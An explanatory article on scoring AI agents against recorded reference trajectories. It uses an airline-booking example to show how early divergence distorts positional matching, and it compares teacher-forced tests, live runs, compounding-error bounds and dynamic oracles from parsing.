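# Scoring AI agents against reference trajectories when they diverge early

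## What a reference trajectory is, with a worked example

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The model picks an action, such as calling a function or tapping a button, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is over. Developers often test agents by comparing their actions, step by step, with a recording of a correct run, known as a reference trajectory or gold trajectory. The comparison takes few resources, and anyone can repeat it. It becomes harder to interpret when the agent does something near the start that isn't in the recording, because the agent may then be in a situation that never arose in the recorded run. Researchers have developed several other scoring methods, partly to deal with this problem, but they disagree about what each one measures.

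### Agents, states and trajectories

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) takes its vocabulary from the general theory of intelligent agents and applies it to software that operates a computer. At each moment t, the computer is in a state, sₜ, which includes everything about it, even processes that aren't visible on screen. The agent gets only a partial view of that state, called an observation, oₜ. A screenshot, for instance, shows the application in the foreground and nothing behind it. The agent then takes an action, aₜ, such as a mouse click, a keypress or a higher-level command.

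The rule that leads from observation to action is the agent's policy, π. In its simplest form, where i is the user's instruction, it reads

aₜ ∼ π( · | oₜ, i)

The sign ∼ means that the agent draws its action from a probability distribution, so it can act differently on the same observation. One screen rarely holds enough information to finish a task, so practical agents also keep a memory of what came before, called the history. The two kinds of test described below differ mainly in whose history the agent sees.

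A trajectory is the full ordered record of one attempt, τ = ((o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁), …). It ends when the agent fulfills the instruction or reaches a step limit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms and counts the model's reasoning as part of the record. The guide distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

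Airline bookings are a convenient example because the state is easy to define. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a test airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The state is the contents of the airline's database. Neither the agent nor the simulated customer can see the database directly, and the agent can access it only through thirteen functions, six of which write to it. Each function is deterministic, so the same call in the same state always has the same effect. The airline also has a written policy (in the ordinary sense, not π) on matters such as baggage and cancellations. The functions enforce some of its rules, and the agent is responsible for following the rest.

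### How people record a reference

The classic method is to record a person doing the task. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to propose tasks on real websites and then demonstrate them in a browser that logged every step. At each step, the worker chose an element on the page and then what to do with it. The tool also saved a snapshot of each page so that researchers could later show an agent what the worker had seen. The researchers checked all 2,411 demonstrations. They discarded 61, revised the task descriptions of 390 others to better match the recorded actions, and cut unnecessary steps from 187.

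A finished reference, in other words, is an edited document. In some cases the editors even fitted the task to the recording.

The procedure is much the same for phones. For *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, annotators carried out each task on a physical device and stored the screenshot, a machine-readable description of the interface and the action at every step. They recorded several valid trajectories per task, which is still unusual. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 16,080 demonstrations across 674 Chinese Android apps. Their annotators drew a box around the target of each click, and any click inside the box counts as the same click.

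An AI model can also write the reference. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), a test on mapping and geographic data, Claude Fable 5 wrote each reference as an ordered list of function calls. Unlike the agents under test, it could access the input data directly and run free-form Python to check the right answer. The test software then executed the list to produce the correct output file, and rejected any call to a function that the agents could not use. The developers excluded Fable 5 from the agents being compared, so no agent is scored against a reference it helped to write. Yao and colleagues had earlier run a GPT-4 agent on each task, then copied and edited its actions, which they found easier than writing a reference from scratch. They also kept rewriting the customer's instructions until they were certain that only one final database state could satisfy them.

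Reference trajectories tend to be short, whoever writes them. *AD-Bench* (2026), a test on advertising analytics, deliberately uses the shortest and most direct expert solution for each of its 225 requests. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) observed in *MobiBench* that human annotators usually take the most direct route anyway. The typical reference therefore shows one efficient route, taken by someone who already knew the way. An agent new to the app may sensibly look around first, but the reference won't include that exploration.

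### The booking example

A customer asks an airline's agent to move booking ZX1 to a Friday flight, and gives the route in the request. In the reference trajectory, the agent makes six calls: it looks up the customer, opens booking ZX1, searches for Friday flights on the route, changes the booking, charges the fee to the customer's card and emails a confirmation. The first three calls only read information, while the last three have real-world effects.

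Four other runs of the same task differ from the reference in different ways.

| Step | Reference | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_customer | read_policy | search_flights | get_customer | get_customer |
| 2 | get_booking ZX1 | get_customer | get_booking ZX1 | get_booking ZX7 | get_booking ZX7 |
| 3 | search_flights | get_booking ZX1 | get_customer | search_flights | search_flights |
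| 4 | change_booking ZX1 | search_flights | change_booking ZX1 | change_booking ZX7 | change_booking ZX7 |
| 5 | charge_fee ZX1 | change_booking ZX1 | charge_fee ZX1 | charge_fee ZX7 | undo_change ZX7 |
| 6 | send_confirmation ZX1 | charge_fee ZX1 | send_confirmation ZX1 | send_confirmation ZX7 | get_booking ZX1 |
| 7 | | send_confirmation ZX1 | | | change_booking ZX1 |
| 8 | | | | | charge_fee ZX1 |
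| 9 | | | | | send_confirmation ZX1 |

In Run A the agent reads the airline's policy and then does exactly what the reference does, one step late. In Run B it makes the three lookups in reverse order. This is harmless because the request already contains the booking number and the route, so no lookup depends on another. In Run C the agent opens the wrong booking, ZX7, at step 2 and never notices. It moves ZX7 to Friday, charges the fee to it and confirms the change. Run D begins the same way, but after changing ZX7 the agent notices the mistake, undoes the change, opens ZX1 and completes the task in nine steps.

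The customer would accept Runs A and B, since both put ZX1 on the Friday flight, with the fee paid and the confirmation sent. The customer would never know about the order of the lookups in Run B. They would reject Run C, which leaves ZX1 on its old flight and moves a booking nobody asked to move. They would accept the result of Run D if the undo put ZX7 back as it was.

### Divergence is not error

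A divergence is the first point where the agent's action differs from the reference, whether or not the action is wrong. An error is an action that is wrong for the task in the state where the agent takes it. Runs A and B diverge at step 1, but neither contains an error. Runs C and D diverge at step 2, and in both runs the diverging action is also an error.

Where a run diverges also depends on what counts as the same action. In the booking example, two calls are the same only if both the function and the booking number match. If only function names had to match, Run C would never diverge, because it calls the same six functions as the reference in the same order. Test designers report both kinds of match, and the two rates can differ widely. On Qu and colleagues' own dataset, a phone agent called UI-TARS-72B chose the recorded type of action on 90% of steps but matched the full recorded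 action on only 75%.

Harmless divergence is common. Im and colleagues had annotators list every valid action at each step of 508 phone tasks and found an average of 2.95 per step. In their example, someone booking a flight can tap the search button, type a destination into the search bar or open a shortcut for exploring trips. With about three valid actions per step and only one in the recording, an agent that picked among them at random would depart from the reference up to two times in three without doing anything wrong.

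An agent often takes different actions when it is given the same question again. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on the same 200 questions, with only three tools to choose from. Depending on the model, the ten runs produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question, and runs with different sequences could still reach the same answer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the wording of repeated coding-agent runs first differed within the first 1% of the trajectory, though a change in wording doesn't always mean a change in action. If an agent doesn't reproduce its own earlier run, there is little reason to expect it to reproduce one by another agent or a person.

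Scattered behaviour can still be a sign of trouble, even though any single departure from a reference may be harmless. In Mehta's data, agents got 82–87% of answers right on questions where their runs took at most two different sequences, but 41–65% where they took four or more. Part of that gap reflects the difficulty of the questions, and the data compare an agent's runs with each other, not with a reference.

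Finding errors requires a judgement about the task. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had human experts label 8,509 agent steps as correct, neutral or incorrect according to each step's effect on the task. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that brings little progress. Two experts labelled each step independently and agreed 89.1% of the time. They could consult official solutions and three models' labels, but a step did not have to match a recording to count as correct. Under their rule, a step that depends on an earlier mistake is incorrect until the agent fixes that mistake, and the step that fixes it is correct. The undo in Run D is such a fix. It isn't in the reference, but it is the right action when ZX7 has just moved to Friday.

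The agent in run D was also lucky. Fan and colleagues point out that tool calls often have effects that an agent cannot reverse, such as an email sent by mistake. If the agent had noticed the problem only after step 6, the confirmation for ZX7 would already have gone out.

Occasionally a departure improves on what the test's designers had in mind. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem from the successor to *τ-bench*. The model failed the test as written, though Anthropic considered its solution better for the user.

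### Teacher-forced tests and live runs

In a live run, such as runs A to D, the agent's own actions take effect and determine what it sees next. In a teacher-forced test, the tester shows the agent the history from the reference, asks for the next action, and notes whether the answer matches the reference action. The tester then adds the reference action to the history, whatever the agent answered. The share of steps that match is the agent's step accuracy.

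The term comes from the training of neural networks that process sequences. After each step, the trainer feeds the correct value back into the network in place of the network's own output, like a teacher who marks each answer in a multi-part exam and then gives the student the right one to use in the next part.

In a teacher-forced test, the agent from Run C answers "get_booking ZX7" at step 2. The tester marks a mismatch, then shows the agent a history in which it opened ZX1, along with the record for ZX1. At step 4 the agent therefore has the record for the right booking and may well change that booking. In the live run, the only booking record it has at step 4 is the one for ZX7.

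*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) used both procedures on customer-service tasks, changing only what went into the agent's context from one step to the next. Under teacher forcing, a wrong choice at one step cannot affect the next. In the live condition, which the paper calls free-running, the agent's own call and reasoning carry forward, and the run ends when a grader confirms that the task is complete or after 20 steps. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) likewise split 84 customer-support conversations into 542 separate predictions, then replayed the same conversations with each model's own history. According to the paper, the separate predictions test whether a model can choose the next action from a correct history, but not whether it can build and maintain such a history itself.

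Until the first mismatch, the two procedures give the agent nearly the same input. The one difference Qu and colleagues note is that a history rebuilt from the reference may lack the reasoning the agent would have written along the way. They propose a hybrid that keeps the agent's own reasoning in the history wherever its action matched the reference, and uses the reference elsewhere. They acknowledge that the hybrid still assumes the agent stays on the reference path.

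Some tests that look live are only partly live. In Laskar and colleagues' replay, the customer's lines stay fixed, and if a tool call doesn't exactly match the reference, the agent gets an error message and up to two more tries. They concede that this may reject valid alternatives. It would probably reject Run A's policy check.

A tester can also make the opposite mistake of stringing teacher-forced answers together and treating them as a run. The offline test for *MemGUI-Agent* (2026), a phone agent, draws 6,479 questions from 295 recorded trajectories. Its developers compute the share of trajectories on which every answer matched, but only as a diagnostic, because the model's own actions never determined the states it saw. Run D could not occur in such a test, because the history always shows the right booking and the agent never has a change to undo. Im and colleagues acknowledge that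 their own fixed-path test cannot measure how well an agent recovers from a mistake.

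## Why later comparisons lose their meaning

The simplest way to score a live run against a reference is positional matching, in which the tester compares step 1 with step 1, step 2 with step 2 and so on, and counts the matches. The table shows the counts for the four booking runs, both when the whole action has to match and when only the function's name does. The reference has six steps, so steps after the sixth in a run don't affect its count.

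| Run | Does the customer get what they asked for? | Whole action matches | Function name matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| B | Yes | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| C | No | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| D | Yes, after an undo | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

These scores are close to useless. Run A did everything right but scores zero. Runs C and D tie, though the customer would accept only one of them. If only function names count, Run C scores highest, even though it is the only run that failed. These problems have four separate causes, which call for different remedies.

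### A shifted index

Run A's mismatches come from how its actions are numbered. Every action after the policy check comes one step late, so the tester compares Run A's "get_customer" with the reference's "get_booking ZX1" at position 2, Run A's "get_booking ZX1" with the reference's "search_flights" at position 3, and so on to the end. None of the six reference actions matches the action at the same position in Run A.

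The penalty depends on when the extra step happens. If the agent had read the policy just before sending the confirmation, it would have scored 5 of 6 for the same seven actions. A missing step shifts the index the other way, so an agent that skipped the customer lookup and did the rest correctly would also score zero.

Sequence alignment fixes this by pairing the steps of two runs while allowing for insertions and deletions. It would find six matches and one extra step in Run A. It helps much less with Run C, where the actions are already in the right positions.

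### A changed state

A reference trajectory contains one action for each state its author went through, and nothing for any other state. The agent in Run C leaves those states at step 2. The database is still the same, but the agent has the record for ZX7 instead of the one for ZX1. After step 4, the database differs too, with ZX7 on the Friday flight and ZX1 on its old one.

The reference's fifth action is "charge_fee ZX1". This would be a mistake in Runs C and D, because the customer would pay for a change that hasn't happened by that point. The right action is Run D's undo, which positional matching marks as a mismatch. Once the state has changed, matching the reference doesn't reliably show whether an action is correct.

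Some divergences don't last. After its three lookups, the agent in Run B has the same information as in the reference, and the database is in the same state. Its last three steps can therefore be compared fairly with the reference's, and all three match. After a divergence, such comparisons are fair only once the run has rejoined the reference's states, which positional matching doesn't check.

Errors that last tend to come early, so many comparisons follow them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and trace each failure to the earliest fault behind it. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, with more than four-fifths of the steps still to come.

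### One mistake counted several times

The agent made one misjudgement in Run C, which was to take ZX7 for the right booking. Positional matching records four mismatches, at steps 2, 4, 5 and 6. The last three did real damage, and a tester measuring total harm would be right to count them. But they add very little evidence about the agent's ability, because a competent agent would also charge the fee to the booking it had just changed if ZX7 were the right one. A run with four unrelated mistakes would get the same score of 2 out of 6.

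The repetition also makes the score depend on when the mistake happens. In a 50-step task, choosing the wrong record at step 2 can produce 49 mismatches, while the same choice at step 49 can produce at most two. When a tester averages scores over many runs, a few early mistakes can outweigh everything else in the average.

The agent in Run D also gets no credit for noticing its mistake. The undo and the fresh look at ZX1, which repair the mistake, make up two of its four mismatches. The other two are the mistake itself and its consequence. The agent's last three actions are all correct and in the reference, but they don't count because they come after position 6.

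Comparing only function names avoids counting Run C's mistake repeatedly, but only because it doesn't detect the mistake at all. Run D loses two points under this looser rule, both for repairing its mistake, so an agent that never notices its mistake scores higher than one that fixes it.

### A mismatch may be a valid alternative

At the first divergence, the agent is still in the same state as the reference, so no later comparison will be fairer. Even there, Run B's harmless change of order and Run C's wrong booking each count as a single mismatch.

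This is more misleading when more actions are valid at each step. Im and colleagues counted about three valid actions per step, which suggests that the problem is large. As an invented example, suppose an agent picks a valid action on 95% of steps, and 60% of those valid choices match the reference. The agent then matches the reference on 57% of steps, takes a valid alternative on 38% and makes an error on 5%. Nearly nine in ten of its mismatches are harmless, so an agent with a low error rate can have poor step accuracy.

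### The arithmetic of compounding

The four causes so far concern the scoring, but there is also reason to expect the agent itself to do worse as a live run goes on. The usual argument is that if an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of success over T steps is pᵀ. For p = 0.95 and T = 20, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the agent would fail almost two tasks in three.

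Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the task length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 95% accuracy per step, an agent's chance of success drops below one half at 14 steps. With 99% accuracy, it drops below one half at 69 steps. The four-point gain lets the agent manage tasks about five times as long, which is why Sinha and colleagues regard small improvements in step accuracy as more valuable than they look.

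They state that the formula assumes an agent's accuracy is constant and independent of what happened earlier, and that the agent never corrects itself. Anyone who puts a measured step accuracy into the formula also assumes that every mismatch with the reference is an error. For the invented agent above, the true accuracy of 95% gives a 36% chance of success over 20 steps, while its 57% agreement with the reference would give about 1 in 76,000.

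The formula may not apply to a system that catches its own errors. At a million steps, an even chance of a perfect run would require fewer than one error per million steps on average. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that nevertheless completed a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with no wrong moves in the final sequence. The system splits the task into tiny parts and takes a vote among repeated attempts at each one, so individual errors rarely get through. The error rate per step stayed stable as the puzzle grew, as the formula assumes, but the voting violated the formula's assumption that errors are never corrected.

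### Ross and Bagnell's bound

A more careful version of the argument comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the program's actions affect what it sees next, unlike in ordinary supervised learning tasks such as labeling photographs, where a label doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A program that steers a car may therefore face situations that the expert's recordings never covered.

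Their bound shows how much this can cost. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability e at each step, as long as it is in states the expert visits. The task has T steps, and each bad step costs at most 1. The chance that the learner makes its first mistake at step t is at most e. In the worst case the learner never gets back, and every step from t to the end is bad, at a cost of T − t + 1. Adding this up over all the steps at which the first mistake could happen gives

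e·T + e·(T − 1) + … + e·1 = e·T(T + 1)/2

which grows with e times T squared. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the expected cost would be only e times T. For an error rate of 1% and a task of 20 steps, that is 0.2 bad steps when mistakes stay isolated and up to 2.1 when they don't. Doubling the task to 40 steps doubles the first figure to 0.4 but roughly quadruples the second, to 8.2.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and eT², up to a constant factor, since a learner can't lose more than the whole task. The paper also constructs environments that make a learner's errors compound, so the worst case can occur.

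A teacher-forced test measures something close to e, because it keeps the agent in the reference's states throughout. The bound therefore limits what high step accuracy can guarantee about live runs, though it doesn't determine how well agents perform in them.

### Why recovery matters

The T² comes entirely from the assumption that the learner never recovers from a mistake. If it instead returns within k steps to a state the expert would visit, each mistake adds at most k bad steps. The expected total is then at most about e·k·T, which grows in proportion to task length. With k = 3, the expected total in the 20-step example is at most 0.6 bad steps instead of 2.1.

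Developers can train for this. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes methods that run over several rounds, in which the learner's own actions help determine which situations the expert demonstrates. The learner therefore sees what the expert would do after a mistake, and the upper bound on its mistakes grows linearly, or nearly so, with the length of the task. The paper's own method, DAgger, did better than earlier approaches in tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

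Today's agents recover from about half of their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 runs of agents on desktop and web tasks, had two AI models mark the errors, and had three researchers check every mark. The agents recovered without help from 725 of 1,403 errors, with a rate of 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. The rate also varied by model. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, and the slowest took 78.

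Agents completed the task in 60% of the runs where they recovered from all their errors, compared with about 21% of the runs where they recovered from none. Some of that difference may be due to easier tasks. Agents that recovered from only some of their errors completed 18% of runs, so partial recovery had no visible benefit, presumably because one unresolved error is often enough to fail a task. The formula pᵀ therefore overstates the harm from roughly half of all errors and is about right for many of the others.

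### The same problem in sentence parsing

Researchers faced the problem of the missing reference action more than a decade ago in one kind of parser, and solved it there. This kind of parser works out the grammar of a sentence by reading from left to right and linking words. At each point it chooses among a few actions, such as linking two words or setting the next word aside for later. Researchers usually trained it by converting the correct set of links, known as the gold tree, into a single sequence of actions and teaching the parser to reproduce that sequence.

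Goldberg and Nivre (2012), in *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing*, call the rule that generates this sequence a static oracle, and they show that it is reliable only along its own path. Their example sentence, "He wrote her a letter," illustrates the problem of valid alternatives, because two different sequences of actions produce the correct tree but the static oracle generates only one of them. If the parser takes three correct actions and then sets "her" aside without linking it to "wrote", it can no longer make that link. Following the static oracle from there produces a tree missing three of the correct links, although the parser could still produce a tree missing only one.

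Their dynamic oracle gives the best next actions from any position, including positions reached by error. It does so by assigning a cost to each action:

cost of an action = (fewest correct links missing from any tree the parser can still reach after the action) − (fewest missing from any tree it could reach before)

An action is optimal if its cost is zero. At least one optimal action always exists, and if there are several, the oracle accepts them all. In the example, setting "her" aside has a cost of 1. Linking "her" to "letter" afterwards has a cost of zero, even though that link isn't in the correct tree, because the proper link for "her" is already lost. Two later actions that the static oracle recommends have a cost of 1 each.

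The definition also prevents repeated counting. Each cost is the difference between two successive positions, so the costs along a run add up to the number of links missing at the end, and the oracle counts each lost link once, against the action that lost it.

Goldberg and Nivre used the dynamic oracle for training. On a standard test set of newspaper text, the parser's labelled accuracy was 87.69% with the static oracle. Accepting alternative sequences during training raised it to 87.83%, and also training from positions the parser had reached by mistake raised it to 88.72%, so most of the gain came from the second change. Across ten languages the average gain was 1.5 points, although Hungarian and Turkish barely changed. *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack-LSTM Parser* (2016) applied the same approach to a neural network and raised accuracy on English from 92.78% to 93.56%,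 on a measure that ignores the type of link. Other researchers wrote dynamic oracles for other kinds of parser, in papers including *Span-Based Constituency Parsing with a Structure-Label System and Provably Optimal Dynamic Oracles* (2016) and *Discontinuous Constituency Parsing with a Stack-Free Transition System and a Dynamic Oracle* (2019).

Scoring an agent this way would be ideal, but it is hard because nobody can list everything an agent might still achieve on a live website. Goldberg and Nivre can score an action by counting the links it rules out, because their parser has four types of action and never removes a link.

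Undo functions also make early mistakes harder to penalise. Under the parsing definition, opening ZX7 in the booking example causes no loss, and neither does changing it, as long as the agent can still reverse the change and reach the correct final database. The first action in Run C to cause a loss would be the confirmation email, or the fee if the airline can't refund it. A tester who wanted to penalise the mistake at step 2 would have to count wasted steps as a loss too.

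### A model's own past errors

The compounding formula also assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely. But a language model's earlier output is part of the input for each new action, so an early error could lead to later ones. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to test the assumption.

The researchers gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. A single early slip would make every later total wrong, so the researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its own previous total correctly. This avoids counting the same error repeatedly, much as a dynamic oracle does.

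Almost all the models were near perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the assumption that it stays constant.

The model's accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level because of the text's length. It fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their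 accuracy.

Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers read this reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Keeping only the most recent turns in the history also helped models that don't reason first, but that works only because a running total requires no older information, whereas an agent changing a booking has to remember which booking it changed.

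Keeping a running sum is very different from real agent work. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning was present in about 20% of failures on general assistant questions, 33% on a shopping site and 48% in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent acts through text. They concede that whether an individual step is correct is a matter of judgement in such tasks.

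*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect in ALFWorld, where the agent has to choose its actions. The researchers paused runs partway through and inserted up to three failed actions, with their error messages, into the agent's history, without changing the household or the number of actions left. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral filler of the same length also lowered it somewhat, and the failures' content accounted for 1.9 to 3.8 points.

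Failed actions in an agent's history have a real but small effect on its success. In ordinary runs of Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 40.1% when the history contained no failed actions and 6.7% when failed actions made up at least 40% of it. But much of that gap is probably because harder tasks produce both more errors and fewer successes.

Coding agents may be more sensitive to earlier failures. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a model by Yang, fitted to a well-known set of software repair tasks. In this model, the error rate is 7.1 times as high when a failed attempt is still in the context. Treating repeated attempts as independent would overstate the chance of at least one success in three tries by 17.4 percentage points. Yang's remedy is to clear the context before retrying, though this also discards whatever the agent learned about why the attempt failed.

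Some evidence suggests that an error followed by its correction is less harmful than an error alone. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 48% of later errors of other types. This is only a correlation, and some types of error may be easier to fix.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also observe in *AgentRewind* that early mistakes may spread through both the agent's context and the state of the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, varied the two separately. They took 319 moments at which an agent had saved a wrong value, froze the environment and let another model continue. The second model got 51% of the next few values right when given an uninformative note, and 66% when given a note that identified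 the mistake and gave the correct value. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

In a second experiment, the researchers paused agents just after a database write and either kept the write or removed it. When the write was missing, a message reporting success lowered the completion rate to 28%, from 45% with a message reporting failure. When the write was present, the success message raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

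A tester therefore can't fix a run that has left the reference path just by replacing the agent's history with the reference's. In Run C, the agent would read that it had moved ZX1 to Friday, while the database still had ZX1 on its old flight. To make the next comparison fair, the tester would also have to update the database to match the reference history.

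## The case for scoring each step on the reference path

Teacher forcing keeps the agent's history consistent with the state of the environment, because both come from the recording. Each step starts from the recorded path regardless of the agent's earlier answers, so one divergence can't affect later comparisons.

The agent from Run C scored 2 of 6 under positional matching. In a teacher-forced test, it would probably lose only the point for step 2. A score of 5 of 6 is fair for an agent that made one bad decision in six, although the customer would still reject its live run.

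The agent from Run A is harder to predict. It might ask for the airline's policy once, lose a point and move on, or it might ask again at every step because the recorded history never includes the policy. Teacher forcing deals with changed states and repeated counting, and usually with the shifted index, but it still marks valid alternatives as mismatches.

### The procedure

In Mind2Web, the agent receives the task, the recorded web page and the recorded actions so far. It answers with a target, such as a button or a text field, and an operation (click, type or select). For type and select, it also supplies the text or the option. Deng and colleagues count a step as successful only if both the target and the operation are right.

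Both parts are necessary because the operation alone is easy to guess. Most recorded actions are clicks, and *Ponder & Press* (2024) reports that answering "click" every time scores over 80% on Mind2Web's measure for operations. Guessing the target is much harder, since the average page in the dataset has 1,135 elements.

The tester also has to decide which targets are equivalent. Clicking a button and clicking the words on it do the same thing, so Deng and colleagues find the nearest clickable element around the recorded target and accept anything visible inside it. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) use similar rules for AndroidControl, a later dataset of phone tasks, in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*. They accept any click within the target's borders, and treat the "go back" command as equivalent to tapping the Back button and opening an app as equivalent to tapping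 its name.

These rules only cover actions with the same immediate effect. They don't help an agent that browses a shop's categories when the recording uses the search bar, an example from *DigiData* (2025).

The last stage is averaging the step scores, and testers do this in different ways. Suppose an agent gets both steps right in a two-step task and four steps right in an eight-step task. Its accuracy is 60% if testers average over all ten steps, but 75% if they average within each task first and then across tasks. Mind2Web uses the second method, which keeps long tasks from dominating the score. It also reports the share of tasks in which every step matched.

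### What a score at every step can reveal

When Mind2Web appeared in 2023, agents were so weak that whole-task scores barely distinguished them. On new tasks from familiar websites, the two best models matched every step in 7.1% and 5.2% of 252 tasks, a difference of about five tasks. The step scores drew on roughly 1,800 decisions. The best model succeeded on 52% of steps on familiar websites, 39% on new websites and 40% on websites from new subject areas. Because the last two figures are so close, Deng and colleagues concluded that the difficulty came mainly from unfamiliar page designs and less from unfamiliar subjects.

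AndroidControl can help show why an agent gets steps wrong. Twenty annotators spent a year recording 15,283 demonstrations in 833 apps, and before each action they typed a short description of what they were about to do. A tester can therefore give the agent only the overall goal, or add the description of the current step as an instruction. The best model in the 2024 experiments, trained on these demonstrations, got 71.5% of steps right with only the goal and 86.6% with both. The gap suggests how much of the difficulty lay in working out what to do next rather than finding the right button.

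Scoring each step also let Li and colleagues see which kinds of action went wrong, which a pass or fail verdict on the whole run wouldn't show. When given only the goal, the model chose the correct type of action at 88% of the steps that called for a click, but recognized the end of the task only 39% of the time.

Their results also show that teacher forcing keeps an error at one step from affecting later ones. Step accuracy stayed roughly flat as tasks grew from 1 to 20 steps, whereas accuracy per turn fell in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where models saw their own earlier answers. The share of AndroidControl tasks with every step correct did fall, from 21.3% for five-step tasks to 7.6% for six-step tasks, mostly because longer tasks have more chances for a mismatch.

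Although recordings are expensive to make, reusing them costs little, and every agent gets the same screens. The 2024 model got about 58% of steps right on apps absent from its training data when given only the goal. *ScaleTrack* (2025) reported 77.9% in the corresponding test on unfamiliar data. Recordings can also cover more apps and websites. Li and colleagues compared the available live test environments in 2024 and found that none offered more than 20 apps or websites, apart from one built from simplified pages.

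A recorded test also has no side effects. Mind2Web's annotators worked on real websites, where booking an appointment or posting a comment would have disturbed other people. For such steps they used an operation called "Click (Fake)", which the recording tool logged as an ordinary click but did not carry out. Testers can later give an agent the same decision repeatedly without making a real booking.

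### Function calls in fixed conversations

Conversations are harder to replay than web pages because the customer's next line depends on what the agent says. In *CONFETTI*, Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025) considered three solutions. A simulated customer can respond to anything, but its errors affect the agent's score. A fixed list of customer lines avoids this problem but penalises an agent that takes the conversation in a different direction. They chose the third option, which is to cut off a finished conversation at each point where the agent should call a function, show the model everything before that point, and score only the next call.

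Human annotators wrote both sides of the 109 conversations, which contain 313 user turns, involve 86 APIs (sets of functions available to the agent) and yield 506 test examples. In some, customers change their minds, leave out necessary details or ask for something the agent can't do. The test doesn't execute any calls and instead takes each call's result from the recording.

The best model, Amazon's Nova Pro, scored about 40%. It scored 53% on turns that needed one call and 17% on turns that needed two. The score for a two-call turn is the product of the scores for its calls, so two calls as hard as the single ones would give about 28%. The model's earlier mistakes can't explain the further drop to 17%, because it was given the correct first call and its result before making the second. Calls in a chain were probably harder in themselves, though the test has only 46 two-call turns.

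The correct history can also make a model look better than it is. One large model, Llama 3.1 405B, seemed to improve in longer conversations. Alkhouli and colleagues suspect that it was picking up the style of the correct calls in the history, and perhaps the dependencies between them. In a live conversation, the earlier calls would have been its own.

### Comparing agents without running them

Ordinary step scoring records only whether the agent's answer matched. A language model also gives a probability to actions it doesn't choose, and Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, use these probabilities to compare agents on shared recordings without running them. An agent here means a model together with its harness, the software that decides how much history the model sees and whether it plans before acting. For each recorded action aₜ and the history hₜ before it,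 they compute

ℓᵢ(t) = ln πᵢ(aₜ | hₜ)

which is the logarithm of the probability that agent i gives to that action. They then subtract the agent's average, ℓ̄ᵢ, to remove differences in overall confidence. The squared distance D² between agents i and j is the average, over all recorded steps, of

[(ℓᵢ(t) − ℓ̄ᵢ) − (ℓⱼ(t) − ℓ̄ⱼ)]²

Suppose agent X gives two recorded actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and agent Y gives them 0.4 and 0.1. Y's probabilities are half of X's at both steps, so the distance between the two agents is zero. An agent with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 would be about 1.4 away from both.

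The distance measures how similarly agents behave, not whether they act correctly. Two agents that both avoid the right action can be a small distance apart, and the recorded runs don't have to be correct.

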